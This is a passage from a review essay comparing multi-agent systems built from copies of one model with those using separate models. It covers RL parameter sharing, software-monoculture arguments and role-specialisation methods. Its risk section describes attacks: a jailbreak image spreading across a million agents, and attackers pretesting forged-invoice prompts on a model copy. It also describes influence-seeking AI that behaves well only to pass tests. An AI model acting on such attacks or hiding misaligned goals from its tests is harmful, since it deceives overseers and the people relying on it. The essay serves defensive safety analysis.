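They also tried to predict which arrangement would perform best by measuring how differently the agents act, comparing how often each agent in a pair took each action over a stretch of time. This measure is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it doesn't reliably predict which tasks suit sharing. DoubleSpread-2 and Tag had similar diversity scores, 17.6 and 17.8, yet sharing did much worse than separate weights on DoubleSpread-2 and slightly better on Tag. Checking that agents are of the same type isn't enough either, because four identical marines did better with separate weights than with full sharing.

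Sharing weights also need not hurt performance much. In *CocoRNA* (2026), where several agents design different parts of an RNA molecule, a shared policy did only slightly worse than separate ones. As a compromise for large mixed teams, Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, sorted agents into groups and shared weights only within each group. This method worked with hundreds of agents, earned more reward than other forms of sharing, and beat fully separate networks on both reward and training speed.

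### Copies of a language model

For language models, a prompt that assigns a role works much like an identity label. The practical arguments for using copies of one model concern cost, testing, maintenance, predictability and quality, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Running copies of one model saves memory. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so five different models of that size need 80 gigabytes, while five copies on one machine can share the same 16. But each copy still has to process its own context and write its own output, so five copies do about five times the computation of one. Engineers can also reduce the memory advantage by having different models take turns on the same hardware. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a training system that does this by moving idle models out of the processors' memory. The paper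 also reports that smaller models can handle simpler roles, and using them may be cheaper than running a copy of the best model in every role.

Feng and colleagues trained teams in which a single model played every role and teams with a separate model for each role. Accuracy, averaged over 16 attempts per question, was close:

| Task and model size | One shared model | One model per role |
|---|---|---|
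| Mathematics, 4 billion weights | 59.0% | 61.1% |
| Mathematics, 8 billion weights | 62.3% | 60.7% |
| Search, 3 billion weights | 36.7% | 36.9% |
| Search, 7 billion weights | 42.5% | 43.8% |

These teams used a training method that adjusts for each role's typical rewards. Under the standard method, the largest search team scored 41.5 per cent with a shared model and 28.0 per cent with separate ones, because the separate models learned to stop searching. Sharing made training more stable in that case.

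But a shared model may not stay ahead as training continues. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) used one model both to search for information and to write answers, mainly to save computation. The shared version was slightly better early in training, but separate versions overtook it and their lead kept growing. This fits Hu and colleagues' account, in which pooled data matters most at the start. The separate versions were LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights on top of a common base model, so a team can specialise without storing several complete models.

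The case for copies sounds strongest in testing, but the saving depends on all the copies meeting the same mix of cases as the test. At the earlier figure of about 4,600 test cases to rule out a failure rate above one in a thousand, five different models would need 23,000 cases, while one test could cover five copies. If 2 per cent of the documents in use are of a kind missing from the test, and the model gets half of them wrong, it fails on at least 1 per cent of all documents, ten times the rate the testers thought they had ruled out. If each copy has a different role, with its own prompt and inputs, the company may have to test each role separately and lose much of the saving. Tests of a single copy also don't show what happens when copies read one another's messages, including whether they cooperate well.

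When a developer retrains a shared model to remove a fault, every copy can receive the improvement at once, whereas a company with five suppliers has to wait for five repairs. But the new weights also go to copies that were working well, so a company using them has to test every role again. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how training for one role can crowd out training for another. In the paper's mathematics teams, some roles wrote full solutions and another gave a final decision. When all roles trained one policy, the deciding role had much more than its proportional share of influence on each update, because its outputs were short and the training averaged over each output's length, so the roles that solved problems learned slowly. Giving longer outputs more weight largely fixed the problem in the run that tried it, although accuracy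 later declined.

Predictability makes the agents easier to supervise. An operator who knows that the model tends to misread handwritten dates knows to check dates in every copy's work. But an attacker can use the same knowledge. Mavroudis and colleagues warn that adversaries can probe cyber-defence agents whose policies always respond in the same way, and suggest adding randomness or rotating policies.

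The last claim is that using copies puts the best available model in every role. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model can be excellent at one kind of work and mediocre at another. A single model may therefore not be the best at everything. But if one model is much better than the rest, mixing in weaker ones can do harm, as in the earlier example of a good and a poor fault inspector.

Zeng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this claim. They trained a model to solve problems alone, then placed copies of it in every role of a team it had never trained with. In their largest mathematics team, three copies answered each problem and a fourth combined the answers. This team solved about 71 per cent of problems, compared with 68 per cent for a team trained together with a separate adapter for each role and 59 per cent for a team trained together on one shared policy. Copies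 also matched or beat trained teams in which one agent made a plan and others carried it out. On mathematics, however, copies did worse than a trained writer and reviewer with separate adapters, where the reviewer could send drafts back. That reviewer learned to return unfinished drafts and the writer learned to complete them, which the model trained alone could not practise. The researchers ran each set-up only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

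## The case that copies of one model make a system fragile

When every agent uses the same model, even a good one, they all share its flaws. This worry comes from computer security, where researchers borrowed the word "monoculture" from farming, where one disease can wipe out a crop whose plants all have the same genes. Geer writes in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* that the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to apply the term to computers, in 1997.

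### One flaw on every machine

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) made the argument about Microsoft Windows in *CyberInsecurity*. Windows made up 94 per cent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. The report was hardly neutral, because its publisher was a trade association that had warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft. But its reasoning applies to any dominant supplier.

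Geer and colleagues wrote that systems survive failure by having spare capacity and by diversifying risk. Spare computers protect well against random breakdowns but do little against an attack that spreads from machine to machine, because the spares have the same vulnerability as the originals. NIMDA and Slammer, two worms (programs that copy themselves across a network), spread quickly through Windows computers because the next machine was likely to be running the same software.

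The report proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry. It overstated the benefit in claiming that this would make the monoculture risk moot. Suppose each machine infected by a worm reaches R others before someone cleans it, and a share f of all machines has the flaw the worm exploits. Early in an outbreak, the worm spreads if R × f is above 1. If f is one half, the worm dies out only if R is below 2, and a worm that tries thousands of addresses could still infect most of the vulnerable half. The cap protects the other half, which may be enough to keep essential services running.

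### The replies

In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) revisited the report he had co-written. He still thought monocultures dangerous but found the report's argument too simple. Computers with the same software differ in their firewalls, settings and antivirus programs, which helps explain why the Storm worm affected only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Diversity also takes money and expertise, and one system locked down by experts is safer than two set up by less expert staff. South American farmers grew hundreds of varieties of potato, but a company can perhaps manage two operating systems, which Schneier considers little better than one.

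Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, went further and defended monoculture, provided that software automatically introduces small differences between the machines. (Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, is not Bruce Schneier.) The two had organised a workshop in 2007 for the US Air Force, which planned to put virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers. The workshop report, Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, distinguishes three kinds of attack:

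- **Configuration attacks** exploit bad settings. A monoculture helps against them, because experts can prepare one configuration carefully and install it everywhere.
- **Technology attacks** exploit errors in the software itself. A monoculture makes them worse, because every machine has the same errors.
- **Trust attacks** exploit the trust that machines place in one another. Diversity makes them easier, because an attacker who needs only one way in has more kinds of machine to try.

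The report advised the Air Force to go ahead because its participants believed bad settings were the main weakness at the time, though they had no data on this. It recommended the automatic differences, such as shuffling where each copy of a program keeps its data in memory, as a defense against technology attacks. The copies still do the same work, but an attack written for one layout will probably crash a copy with a different layout instead of taking control of it. This protection works only some of the time, and a crash can also do harm.

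Geer later acknowledged in ACM Queue, a computing magazine, that there are advantages to having all computers alike and advantages to having them all different. Which matters more depends largely on how many machines an attacker needs. Take five AI agents, and suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding an attack on any given model. Suppose too that these chances are independent across models, and that an attack on a model works on all its copies. The attacker then succeeds with these probabilities:

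| Agents | One agent is enough | All five are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Five copies of one model | 10% | 10% |
| Five unrelated models | 41% | 0.001% |

The attacker captures half an agent on average in both cases, but copies are all captured together. That is worse for the five invoice checkers described earlier, which protect the company only if at least one of them objects. It is better when every agent can open the same customer database, because one captured agent is enough to do all the damage, and with copies it is less likely that any agent is captured.

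### From computers to AI agents

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, call the AI version of this danger "monoculture collapse". Two broader surveys also describe it. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), Anwar and colleagues trace it to the cost of training large models, which leads many agents to run on the same or similar learned components. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to power many of the world's agents, because few developers can afford to build leading ones.

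The Air Force workshop's categories apply fairly well to AI agents. Bad settings correspond to careless prompts and excessive permissions, and software errors correspond to weaknesses in the weights. The equivalent of shuffled memory is less clear. Anwar and colleagues ask whether giving each agent a different "personality" or set of ethical principles would be enough, or whether fine-tuning could make agents more diverse, and leave both questions open. Prompts may not be enough, because a new prompt leaves the weights unchanged, whereas shuffling memory removes the exact details that an attack relies on.

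The argument against copies is a bundle of separate claims, and some are much stronger than others.

### Redundancy and shared blind spots

When agents check one another's work, adding more of them makes a system safer only to the extent that they fail on different cases, as the earlier calculations showed. If five copies each process a fifth of the invoices, no copy checks another's work. Replacing four of them with different models that are equally accurate would leave the average number of errors unchanged, but the errors would be less likely to come all at once.

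Copies that receive the same input have the same blind spots because they are the same model. Reid and colleagues consider this the normal situation today, because making agents different takes resources and makes them harder to maintain and less predictable than a standard model. A company can still choose to vary its own agents, but it can't choose which models its suppliers use. In their 2026 framework for Australia's AI Safety Institute, Reid and colleagues make the general point that controls move beyond a single organisation's reach as its agents deal with outsiders.

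Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* acknowledges that monoculture collapse was largely a theoretical concern in mid-2025, but reports that evidence has since begun to confirm it. Its main example is a study of more than 350 language models, which found that errors overlapped heavily even between models from different companies. Because the study compared different models, it doesn't show how many more blind spots copies of one model would share. If anything, it weakens the case for the usual remedy, which is to buy models from several developers.

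### One input that works on every copy

Reid and colleagues warn that a single hostile prompt or unusual case can trigger the same failure in every agent that shares the model. If the model is sold publicly, an attacker can also test attacks in advance. For example, a fraudster who wants a company's agents to accept a forged invoice can try a thousand wordings on a private copy of the model and send the company only the one that works.

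Hammond and colleagues cite a more dramatic example from Gu and colleagues, who showed that one doctored image could take over a network of up to a million agents that process both images and text. The image carries a jailbreak, an input that makes a model ignore its safety training, and the agents pass it on in their routine exchanges. The number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of infected agents doubled at every step, for instance, infecting a million would take about twenty steps. The failure spreads by contagion, but the image has to work on each agent that receives it, and shared weights make that much more likely.

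The rule for worms implies that mixing in other models could slow or stop such an outbreak, as long as the image failed on those models. But the image might work on them too. Anwar and colleagues cite several studies in which the same jailbreaks worked on different language models, so attackers do not always need their targets to share weights.

Schneier's point about the Storm worm also applies to copies of one model. Two companies may run the same model with different filters, instructions and permissions, so an attack that succeeds at one may fail at the other, or may take control of an agent that can't make payments. Copies within one company usually share more of this setup, which makes them more like the Air Force's identical desktops. Even then, an attack may work on a given copy only some of the time, because the model's outputs are randomly sampled.

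### One update that changes every copy

A developer who replaces a model's weights can change the behaviour of every agent that runs on it. Hammond and colleagues imagine an update that accidentally connects or disconnects a vast number of agents and applications. Reid and colleagues describe a real case that comes close, though the fault was in an instruction rather than the weights. xAI's chatbot Grok appeared to misread a line in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message. The line told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and Grok seemed to treat this as an order to be politically incorrect. One badly worded sentence can therefore affect every copy that receives it, and could also affect agents running on a different model if they had the same instructions.

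Hammond and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, releasing updates gradually, so that some copies stay on the old weights while operators watch the others. This means copies of a model need not all fail at once, but it will miss rare faults. If a fault affects one invoice in 10,000 and the first updated copies process 5,000 invoices, the chance that they encounter it is only about 39 per cent.

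Waiting is also dangerous when the update closes a security hole. The Slammer worm exploited a flaw whose patch was already six months old. Geer and colleagues explain that some users had good reason to delay, because Microsoft's patches regularly created new flaws and mandatory ones were arriving every six days.

### Agreement that looks like confirmation

When five copies of a model make the same mistake, an operator sees five agents that agree. *Scaling Sameness* warns that this agreement can look exactly like a system working as intended.

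The software inspectors in the earlier example show how much agreement among copies can mislead. Each inspector misses 10 per cent of faults, including 8 per cent that every copy misses. Suppose half of all programs contain a fault and the inspectors never raise a false alarm. A program that one copy passes still has a 9.1 per cent chance of containing a fault, and if five copies pass it, the chance falls only to 7.4 per cent. A manager who assumed the five reviews were independent would put the chance at 0.001 per cent, and might cancel the human inspection that would have caught the fault.

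Gradient Institute recommends treating unanimous agreement as a possible warning sign, especially when a case is ambiguous or new. Copies also agree when a question is easy and they are all correct, so unanimity is suspicious only where independent reviewers would probably have disagreed.

The UK's AI Security Institute has applied the same concern to safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next AI system is safe. Someone must then combine their results into one estimate of the risk. If the agents share weights, training data and methods, the uncertainties in their results will be correlated, and anyone who treats the results as independent evidence will be overconfident. This can happen even when no individual result is wrong. In many fields later work would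 expose the mistake, but here a developer might release a dangerous system before anyone noticed.

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers also share biases, but argue that the agents' shared weights, data and training add correlations beyond those in human research. They do not measure how much correlation this adds.

### A wrong goal in every copy

Developers shape a language model's goals indirectly, by rewarding certain behaviour in training. The model may learn a goal that produces the right behaviour in training but leads to different behaviour in use. If it does, every copy of the model starts with the same wrong goal.

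*Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if later AI systems closely resemble the first advanced one, whether that system has the right goals will largely determine whether its successors do. One commenter disputed the post's further step from similar goals to sudden change, writing that the usual reasons to expect gradual change apply to a group of AI systems as much as to one. Gradual change would leave time for small failures to serve as warnings, and a failure in one copy would be a warning about all the others.

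Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) is the best-known description of many automated systems failing together. Christiano fears that training will produce systems that seek influence and behave well only because doing so gains them influence. Society might eventually depend on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed at once. In his scenario, a few systems fail during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack. Their failures push other systems into conditions they never met in training, and those systems fail too.

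Christiano's concern extends to a whole economy of different interacting systems, so it doesn't depend on shared weights. But copies of one model could make such a collapse faster, because the same conditions would tend to trigger the same behaviour in all of them, even without communication.

Separate training doesn't necessarily reduce this danger. Suppose each newly trained model has a 10 per cent chance of learning a dangerous goal, independently of the others. With five such models, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one is dangerous, while with five copies of one model, there is a 10 per cent chance that all are. Copies are safer if a single dangerous system is enough for a catastrophe, but worse if sound systems could contain a dangerous one.

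### What logic settles and what needs measuring

We can accept some of these premises without an experiment. Redundancy and agreement among agents are useful only to the extent that the agents are independent. Copies with the same weights and the same input have the same chance of producing any given output, so if one copy has a weakness or goal in every context, all the copies have it. An update sent to all the copies at once also changes all of them.

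Researchers need to measure how much of a model's error remains when its prompt and task change, and how often an attack that works on one copy also works on another with different instructions and filters. They also need to test whether other models avoid the same errors and attacks, since copies are a poor choice only if the alternatives fail more independently. For faulty updates, the main unknown is how often a gradual release exposes the fault in time. Wrongly learned goals are the hardest to measure, because a model that behaves well only to gain influence could pass the same tests as a model with the right goals.

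## Can agents with identical weights learn different roles?

Agents that share weights and receive the same input have the same chance of taking each action. This is a handicap when they must act differently, such as when two vehicles meet at a narrow bridge and one has to wait. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021) designed a small game to show how large the handicap can be, in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

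### A game that identical agents almost always lose

An even number of agents, n, each choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The team earns a reward of 1 if the first half chooses 0 and the second half chooses 1, or the other way round, and nothing otherwise. Agents with separate policies can earn the reward every time, because the first half can always choose 0 and the second half can always choose 1.

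Now give all the agents one policy and no way to tell themselves apart. The policy can only set a single probability, p, that an agent chooses 0. Since the agents draw independently, each of the two winning combinations comes up with probability pⁿᐟ²(1 − p)ⁿᐟ². The expected reward is therefore

J(p) = 2[p(1 − p)]ⁿᐟ².

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is ½, where it equals ¼. The best that a shared policy can do is

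2 × (¼)ⁿᐟ² = 2/2ⁿ.

Four agents win 12.5 per cent of the time, and ten agents win 0.2 per cent of the time.

The success rate falls this steeply because only two particular splits win, so it matters which agents choose 0. If any even split won, four agents with a shared policy would succeed 37.5 per cent of the time and ten agents about 25 per cent. Many practical tasks are closer to this easier version. For example, a team of interchangeable robots may need one robot at each door, but it doesn't matter which robot goes where. A shared policy still does much worse than separate ones in the easier game, but its success rate no longer shrinks exponentially as agents are added.

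Giving each agent an identity label removes the limit. If each agent's input includes its own number i, one policy can choose 0 whenever i is at most n/2 and 1 otherwise, which wins every time. Terry and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, covers the general case. Different observations can also allow agents with identical weights to take different roles. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites a 2019 experiment in which simulated hide-and-seek players with shared policy weights developed a division of labour, although their only training signal was a team reward. Kuba and colleagues' limit applies when agents with the same observations must act differently.

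Separate policies do not guarantee success either. Kuba and colleagues describe two agents who each pick a number and earn the product. At first, agent 1's picks average −0.25 and agent 2's picks average 0.25. Agent 1 would gain by raising its average, because agent 2's number is usually positive, and agent 2 would gain by lowering its own. If both shift by 1, the largest step the example permits, the averages become 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward falls from −0.06 to −0.56. If agent 2 instead moves after agent 1, it raises its average too, and the expected reward rises to 0.94. Kuba and colleagues built this turn-taking into HAPPO, a training method for agents with separate networks.

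### Why labels often fail in training

A label makes the right policy possible, but training may not produce it. *HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compared separate networks, one shared network, and one shared network with labels on two simple games. The Specialisation Game rewards agents for taking different actions, and the Synchronisation Game rewards them for taking the same one. The agents could see the whole team's previous actions. The table gives average rewards over ten training runs.

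| Agents | Specialisation: separate | Shared | Shared with label | Synchronisation: separate | Shared | Shared with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **0.88** | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.83 | **1.00** | 0.91 |
| 4 | **0.74** | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.32 | **1.00** | 0.67 |
| 8 | **0.68** | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 | **1.00** | 0.54 |
| 16 | **0.64** | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 | **1.00** | 0.55 |

In the Specialisation Game, labels roughly doubled the reward of the larger teams that shared a network, but these teams still did far worse than teams with separate networks. Separate networks did badly in the Synchronisation Game, where sixteen of them almost never agreed. Labels hurt the shared network in that game because they let it treat agents differently when the task required them to act alike.

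Tessera and colleagues blame gradient interference, in which training on one agent's experience pulls the shared weights one way and training on another's pulls them back. A tiny network illustrates it. Suppose the network computes a score wx + vᵢ, where x is the observation, w is a shared weight and vᵢ is the weight attached to agent i's label. A higher score makes the agent more likely to turn left. Two agents both observe x = 1, but agent 1 should turn left and agent 2 right. Agent 1's experience pushes w and v₁ up, while agent 2's pushes w and v₂ down. Written as changes to (w, v₁, v₂), the two updates are

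(1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, −1).

Cosine similarity measures how closely two updates align, from 1 when they point the same way, through 0 when they are at right angles, to −1 when they are opposite. For these two updates, it is −0.5. If the observation consisted of nine such numbers instead of one, it would be −0.9, because most of each update would go into weights where the two cancel. Without the observation, the updates would be (1, 0) and (0, −1), which are at right angles and so do not conflict.

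In a network this small, the labels would still eventually separate the agents, because v₁ and v₂ keep moving in the right directions. In a deeper network, though, the observation and the label pass through the same neurons, so a change made for one agent can also alter the effect of another agent's label.

Tessera and colleagues tested the idea by hiding the observations, so that the shared network received only the label. This network did better in the Specialisation Game than the one that received both, at every team size they tried. The cosine similarity between its updates was near zero, while for the network with both inputs it was negative. Most tasks require observations, so the experiment helps diagnose the problem but doesn't solve it. They also cite a 2022 paper by Fu and colleagues among the earlier work on the difficulty of getting varied behaviour from shared networks.

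Interference harms performance less when the training signal is good. In Navigation, where simulated robots earn reward for any progress towards their goals, labelled shared networks did about as well as separate ones in teams of two and four, even when each robot had its own goal. They did worse than separate networks in Dispersion, where four agents must collect different pieces of food and earn nothing until they reach one.

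### Grouping agents and dividing the network

An early remedy was to share weights only among agents that need similar behaviour. Christianos and colleagues' 2021 method, whose results appeared earlier, has to discover which agents those are. Li, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Parameter Sharing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe its steps:

1. The agents act for a while, and the program records every observation, action, reward and next observation.
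2. The program trains an encoder, which turns an agent's number into a short vector. It trains a decoder alongside, which uses this vector, an observation and an action to predict the reward and the next observation.
3. A clustering algorithm sorts the agents' vectors into groups.
4. Each group trains one shared network of its own.

The encoder receives only the agent's number, so the vector can carry only lasting facts about the agent, such as which targets earn it a reward. Agents that operate under the same rules end up with similar vectors and in the same group.

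This method, called SePS for short, uses far fewer weights than giving each agent its own network when a team is large but has few types of agent. Blind-particle Spread, one of the tests in the 2023 paper, had ten agents in each of three colours. Each agent had to find the landmark of its own colour without seeing any agent's colour, including its own. SePS needed three networks instead of the thirty required for full separation. But each network learns only from its own group's experience, which made SePS learn inefficiently in a foraging game where all the agents had similar tasks.

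Li, Lou and colleagues proposed AdaPS to keep the groups without storing several networks. It sorts the agents as SePS does, then feeds the average vector of each group into a small network with fixed random weights. This network scores every neuron in the main policy network between 0 and 1. A group uses only the neurons that score above 0.2, so each group has its own subnetwork inside one network of ordinary size. Since the threshold is low, the subnetworks probably overlap a good deal, and any neuron they share still learns from more than one group.

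How well each method did depended on what the task required, based on four training runs per task. In Blind-particle Spread, separate networks did best, AdaPS came close, and full sharing without labels did badly. In the foraging game, AdaPS did best, full sharing was slightly worse, and separate networks did poorly. In a warehouse where different types of robot had completely different deliveries to make, every method except plain full sharing performed about equally well.

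Neither SePS nor AdaPS would help in Kuba and colleagues' game, where all agents have the same actions and face the same rules. The encoder would find no differences between them, and a clustering algorithm would have no basis for separating those that should choose 0 from those that should choose 1. Both methods suit teams whose members already differ. Agents that start out the same need some other way to divide their labour.

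### Rewarding agents for being recognisable

The 2021 paper by Li and colleagues that defends shared weights also offers a way to create such a division. (Its lead author, Chenghao Li, is not the Dapeng Li of AdaPS.) It pays agents a bonus for behaviour that reveals who they are. The quantity it tries to increase is the mutual information between an agent's identity and its trajectory τ, the record of what it saw and did:

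I(τ; id) = H(τ) − H(τ | id).

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula takes the uncertainty about an agent's trajectory and subtracts what remains once we know which agent it is. Suppose four agents can each visit one of four rooms. If each always visits a different room, an observer starts with two bits of uncertainty about the room and has none after learning the agent's identity, so the mutual information is two bits. If all four visit the same room, or if each picks a room at random, learning the agent's identity doesn't reduce the uncertainty, and the mutual information is zero. The measure is therefore higher when agents differ consistently than when they act randomly.

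A program can't calculate this exactly in a complicated game, so Li and colleagues estimate it in two parts. An agent earns a bonus when its preferences among actions differ from those of the average teammate, and when knowing its identity makes it easier to predict what it will see next. Training adds the bonus to the ordinary team reward.

Each agent also needs somewhere to store its differences. Li and colleagues write its estimate of future reward as

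Qᵢ = Q_shared + Qᵢ,own,

where a common network produces the first part and the agent's own network the second. A penalty on the size of Qᵢ,own keeps it near zero except where a difference pays.

Researchers demonstrated the method in a maze game with four agents. The agents start in a central room and can see only the 5 × 5 grid around them. Corridors of different lengths lead to four outer rooms with three dots in each, and agents that enter the same room compete for its dots. Agents trained with the bonus spread out to different rooms. Their own networks had the most influence in the central room and the corridors, where the agents had to separate, and the shared network had more influence once they were inside a room looking for dots. The method also outperformed the methods it was compared with on all three football scenarios in the paper, which reward a team only for scoring.

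However, the bonus changes what the agents optimize for. An agent could, in principle, earn it by following a distinctive but useless route, so developers must balance the bonus against the real reward, and the right balance may differ from task to task.

### Generating each agent's weights

Tessera and colleagues attack the interference itself. Their method, HyperMARL, uses a hypernetwork, which is a network whose output is the weights of another network. A decision takes three steps:

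1. The hypernetwork h receives a vector eᵢ that identifies agent i, and nothing about the agent's surroundings.
2. It outputs a complete set of policy weights, θᵢ = h(eᵢ).
3. A policy network with those weights reads the observation and chooses an action.

Training changes only the hypernetwork and, in one version, the identity vectors. If ψ stands for the hypernetwork's weights, the direction of each update is

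Σᵢ Jᵢ Zᵢ.

Here Zᵢ is the average change to agent i's policy implied by its experience in the batch. Jᵢ converts Zᵢ into a change to ψ and depends only on the agent's identity. The noise in each agent's experience therefore averages out before the changes from different agents are combined. In an ordinary network with labels, the noise and the labels mix from the start.

A simple hypernetwork gives each agent its own row of numbers and adds the same common row to each. Without the common row, this would be equivalent to training separate networks. A deeper hypernetwork shares more between agents, and can give two agents similar weights when they need to behave similarly.

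HyperMARL matched separate networks in Dispersion, where a labelled shared network failed even with longer training. In a task where 17 agents jointly control a simulated human body, HyperMARL beat the shared network and performed about as well as methods with separate ones. It was also competitive in simulated battles where uniform behaviour works well, although some shared networks learned the easier maps slightly faster. When Tessera and colleagues fed observations into the hypernetwork along with the identity vectors, performance dropped in both tasks they tried, which supports their explanation. The identity vectors also adapted to the task, becoming more similar among four agents with a common goal and staying about as far apart as at the start among four with different goals.

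A network that generates all the weights of another network, as HyperMARL's does, is usually large. HyperMARL's agents also have identical weights only in a loose sense, because they share the generator but each acts on its own weights. The other successful methods also limit sharing. SePS gives each group of agents its own network, AdaPS gives each group a different set of neurons, and Li and colleagues give each agent an extra network. Most of the evidence that agents with shared weights can learn distinct roles therefore comes from partial sharing.

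### Measuring diversity and setting it in advance

Researchers need a number for how differently a team's policies behave. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a measure called System Neural Diversity, or SND. It shows the same observations to every agent's policy and averages the distance between the actions of each pair:

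SND = 2 / (n(n − 1)|O|) × Σ_{i<j} Σₒ W₂(πᵢ(o), πⱼ(o)).

O is a set of observations collected during training, and |O| is its size. W₂ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one agent's distribution of actions would have to move to match the other's. If the policies involve no randomness, W₂ is the straight-line distance between the two agents' actions.

Take two robots that each choose a push in two dimensions, and two observations. In the first, the robot stands between the two goals. Robot 1 pushes left, (−1, 0), and robot 2 pushes right, (1, 0), so the distance is 2. In the second, both goals lie to the north and both robots push (0, 1), so the distance is 0. With n = 2 and |O| = 2, the formula gives

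SND = ½ × (2 + 0) = 1.

SND compares what agents would do in the same situation, so a team sharing one unlabelled policy has an SND of zero even if its members are in different places doing different work. SND also doesn't measure whether agents make the same mistakes. The two robots could push in opposite directions and both overlook the same obstacle, so a high SND doesn't rule out correlated failure.

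Bettini and colleagues' method, DiCo, lets the designer fix the SND in advance. Each agent's policy is the sum of a shared part and a scaled deviation of its own:

πᵢ(o) = π_shared(o) + (target SND / SND of the deviations) × deviationᵢ(o).

The shared part is the same for every agent, so it cancels when we compare two of them. Multiplying all the deviations by 3 therefore triples every distance and the SND. In the example, the shared part could be (0, 0) between the goals, with deviations of −1 and +1, and (0, 1) south of the goals, with no deviations. The deviations then have an SND of 1. For a target of 3, DiCo would multiply them by 3, so the robots would push three times as hard in opposite directions between the goals and still agree when both goals lay to the north. Training determines in which situations the robots use the permitted difference.

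DiCo does not change the reward, unlike methods that add a bonus for being recognisable. Bettini and colleagues tested it with three to five training runs per setting. In a navigation task with two goals, agents with a diversity target of zero stopped halfway between the goals, and reward rose with the target. In Dispersion, four agents with a target of zero travelled as a group from one piece of food to the next. Agents with separate, unconstrained policies did better, but two of them sometimes went after the same piece. With a target of 6, the agents learned the best strategy, and learned it sooner.

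In a game of tag with two chasers, separate policies trained without a diversity constraint settled at an SND of about 0.3, and both chasers simply ran after their target. When Bettini and colleagues constrained the SND to 0.6, the reward almost doubled, and the chasers learned to cut off escape routes and close in from two sides. Separate weights had allowed the chasers to divide the work, but training without the constraint had not led them to do it, which shows that agents can end up too similar even when they share no weights.

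DiCo only works when actions are continuous quantities such as forces, and the designer has to know roughly how much diversity the task needs. In one of the paper's tasks, setting the diversity target below the level that unconstrained agents reached helped the agents learn. Tessera and colleagues, who compared DiCo with HyperMARL, had trouble finding good targets for more than two agents.

### When a task rewards difference

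*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) looks for a general answer in how rewards are calculated. It considers team rewards with two stages. An inner rule combines the agents' efforts on each task into a score, and an outer rule combines the task scores into the team reward.

Suppose four agents each have one hour to spend on four documents. A document's score is the longest time any one agent spends on it, and the team's reward is the score of its worst document. If the agents all behave alike, they do best by each spending a quarter of an hour on every document, for a reward of ¼. If each takes a different document, every document gets a full hour and the reward is 1. Under the opposite rules, a document's score is the shortest time any agent spends on it, and the reward is the score of the best document. The agents then do best by all spending their hour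 on the same document, so identical agents can earn the maximum reward of 1.

In general, diverse teams do better when the inner rule is convex and the outer rule is concave. Roughly, a convex rule such as the maximum rewards concentrating effort in a few agents, and a concave rule such as the minimum rewards even results across tasks. This result predicted where diverse teams would do better in simple one-step games, and it also predicted this well in simulations of goal capture and two-against-two tag.

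Checking often works better when the checkers look for different things. For the invoice checkers described earlier, one objection is enough to stop a payment, and the company needs protection against every common type of forgery. The company is therefore better protected if each checker concentrates on a different type than if they all spread their attention in the same way. The checkers don't need separate weights to do this, since labels or instructions may be enough to direct each one's attention.

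How much agents need to differ can also change within a single task. Hu and colleagues followed a battle between four marines and three zealots in StarCraft II. The marines acted differently from one another while moving into position, much more alike while firing at a single target, and differently again after the enemy broke up their formation. Li and colleagues' maze shows a similar pattern, as does DiCo's navigation task, where the agents learned to differ mostly in the space between the goals. If agents need different behaviour only at certain moments, a large shared network with a small separate part for each agent is a sensible design.

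### Training teams of language models

Since 2025, several groups have used reinforcement learning to train teams of language models in which each model's prompt assigns it a role. The models in a team either share one set of weights or have separate weights for each role.

Zhao and colleagues trained pairs of agents. For programming, one agent wrote the code and the other wrote tests for it. For mathematics, one reasoned in words and the other could run code. For puzzles and route planning, one used tools and the other checked the results and chose the actions. Each agent earned rewards for the team's success and for its own part of the work. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with role prompts alone, after training one shared model, and after training a separate model for each role.

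| Task | 1.7 billion weights: prompts only | Shared | Per role | 8 billion weights: prompts only | Shared | Per role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 69.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 72.0 | **99.5** | 99.0 |
| Sokoban (puzzle) | 0.0 | 10.0 | **11.5** | 16.0 | 96.0 | **98.0** |
| Plan-Path (routes) | 10.0 | 96.0 | **97.0** | 71.0 | 93.0 | **96.0** |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 19.0 | 20.9 | **24.0** | 28.0 | 30.3 | **33.1** |
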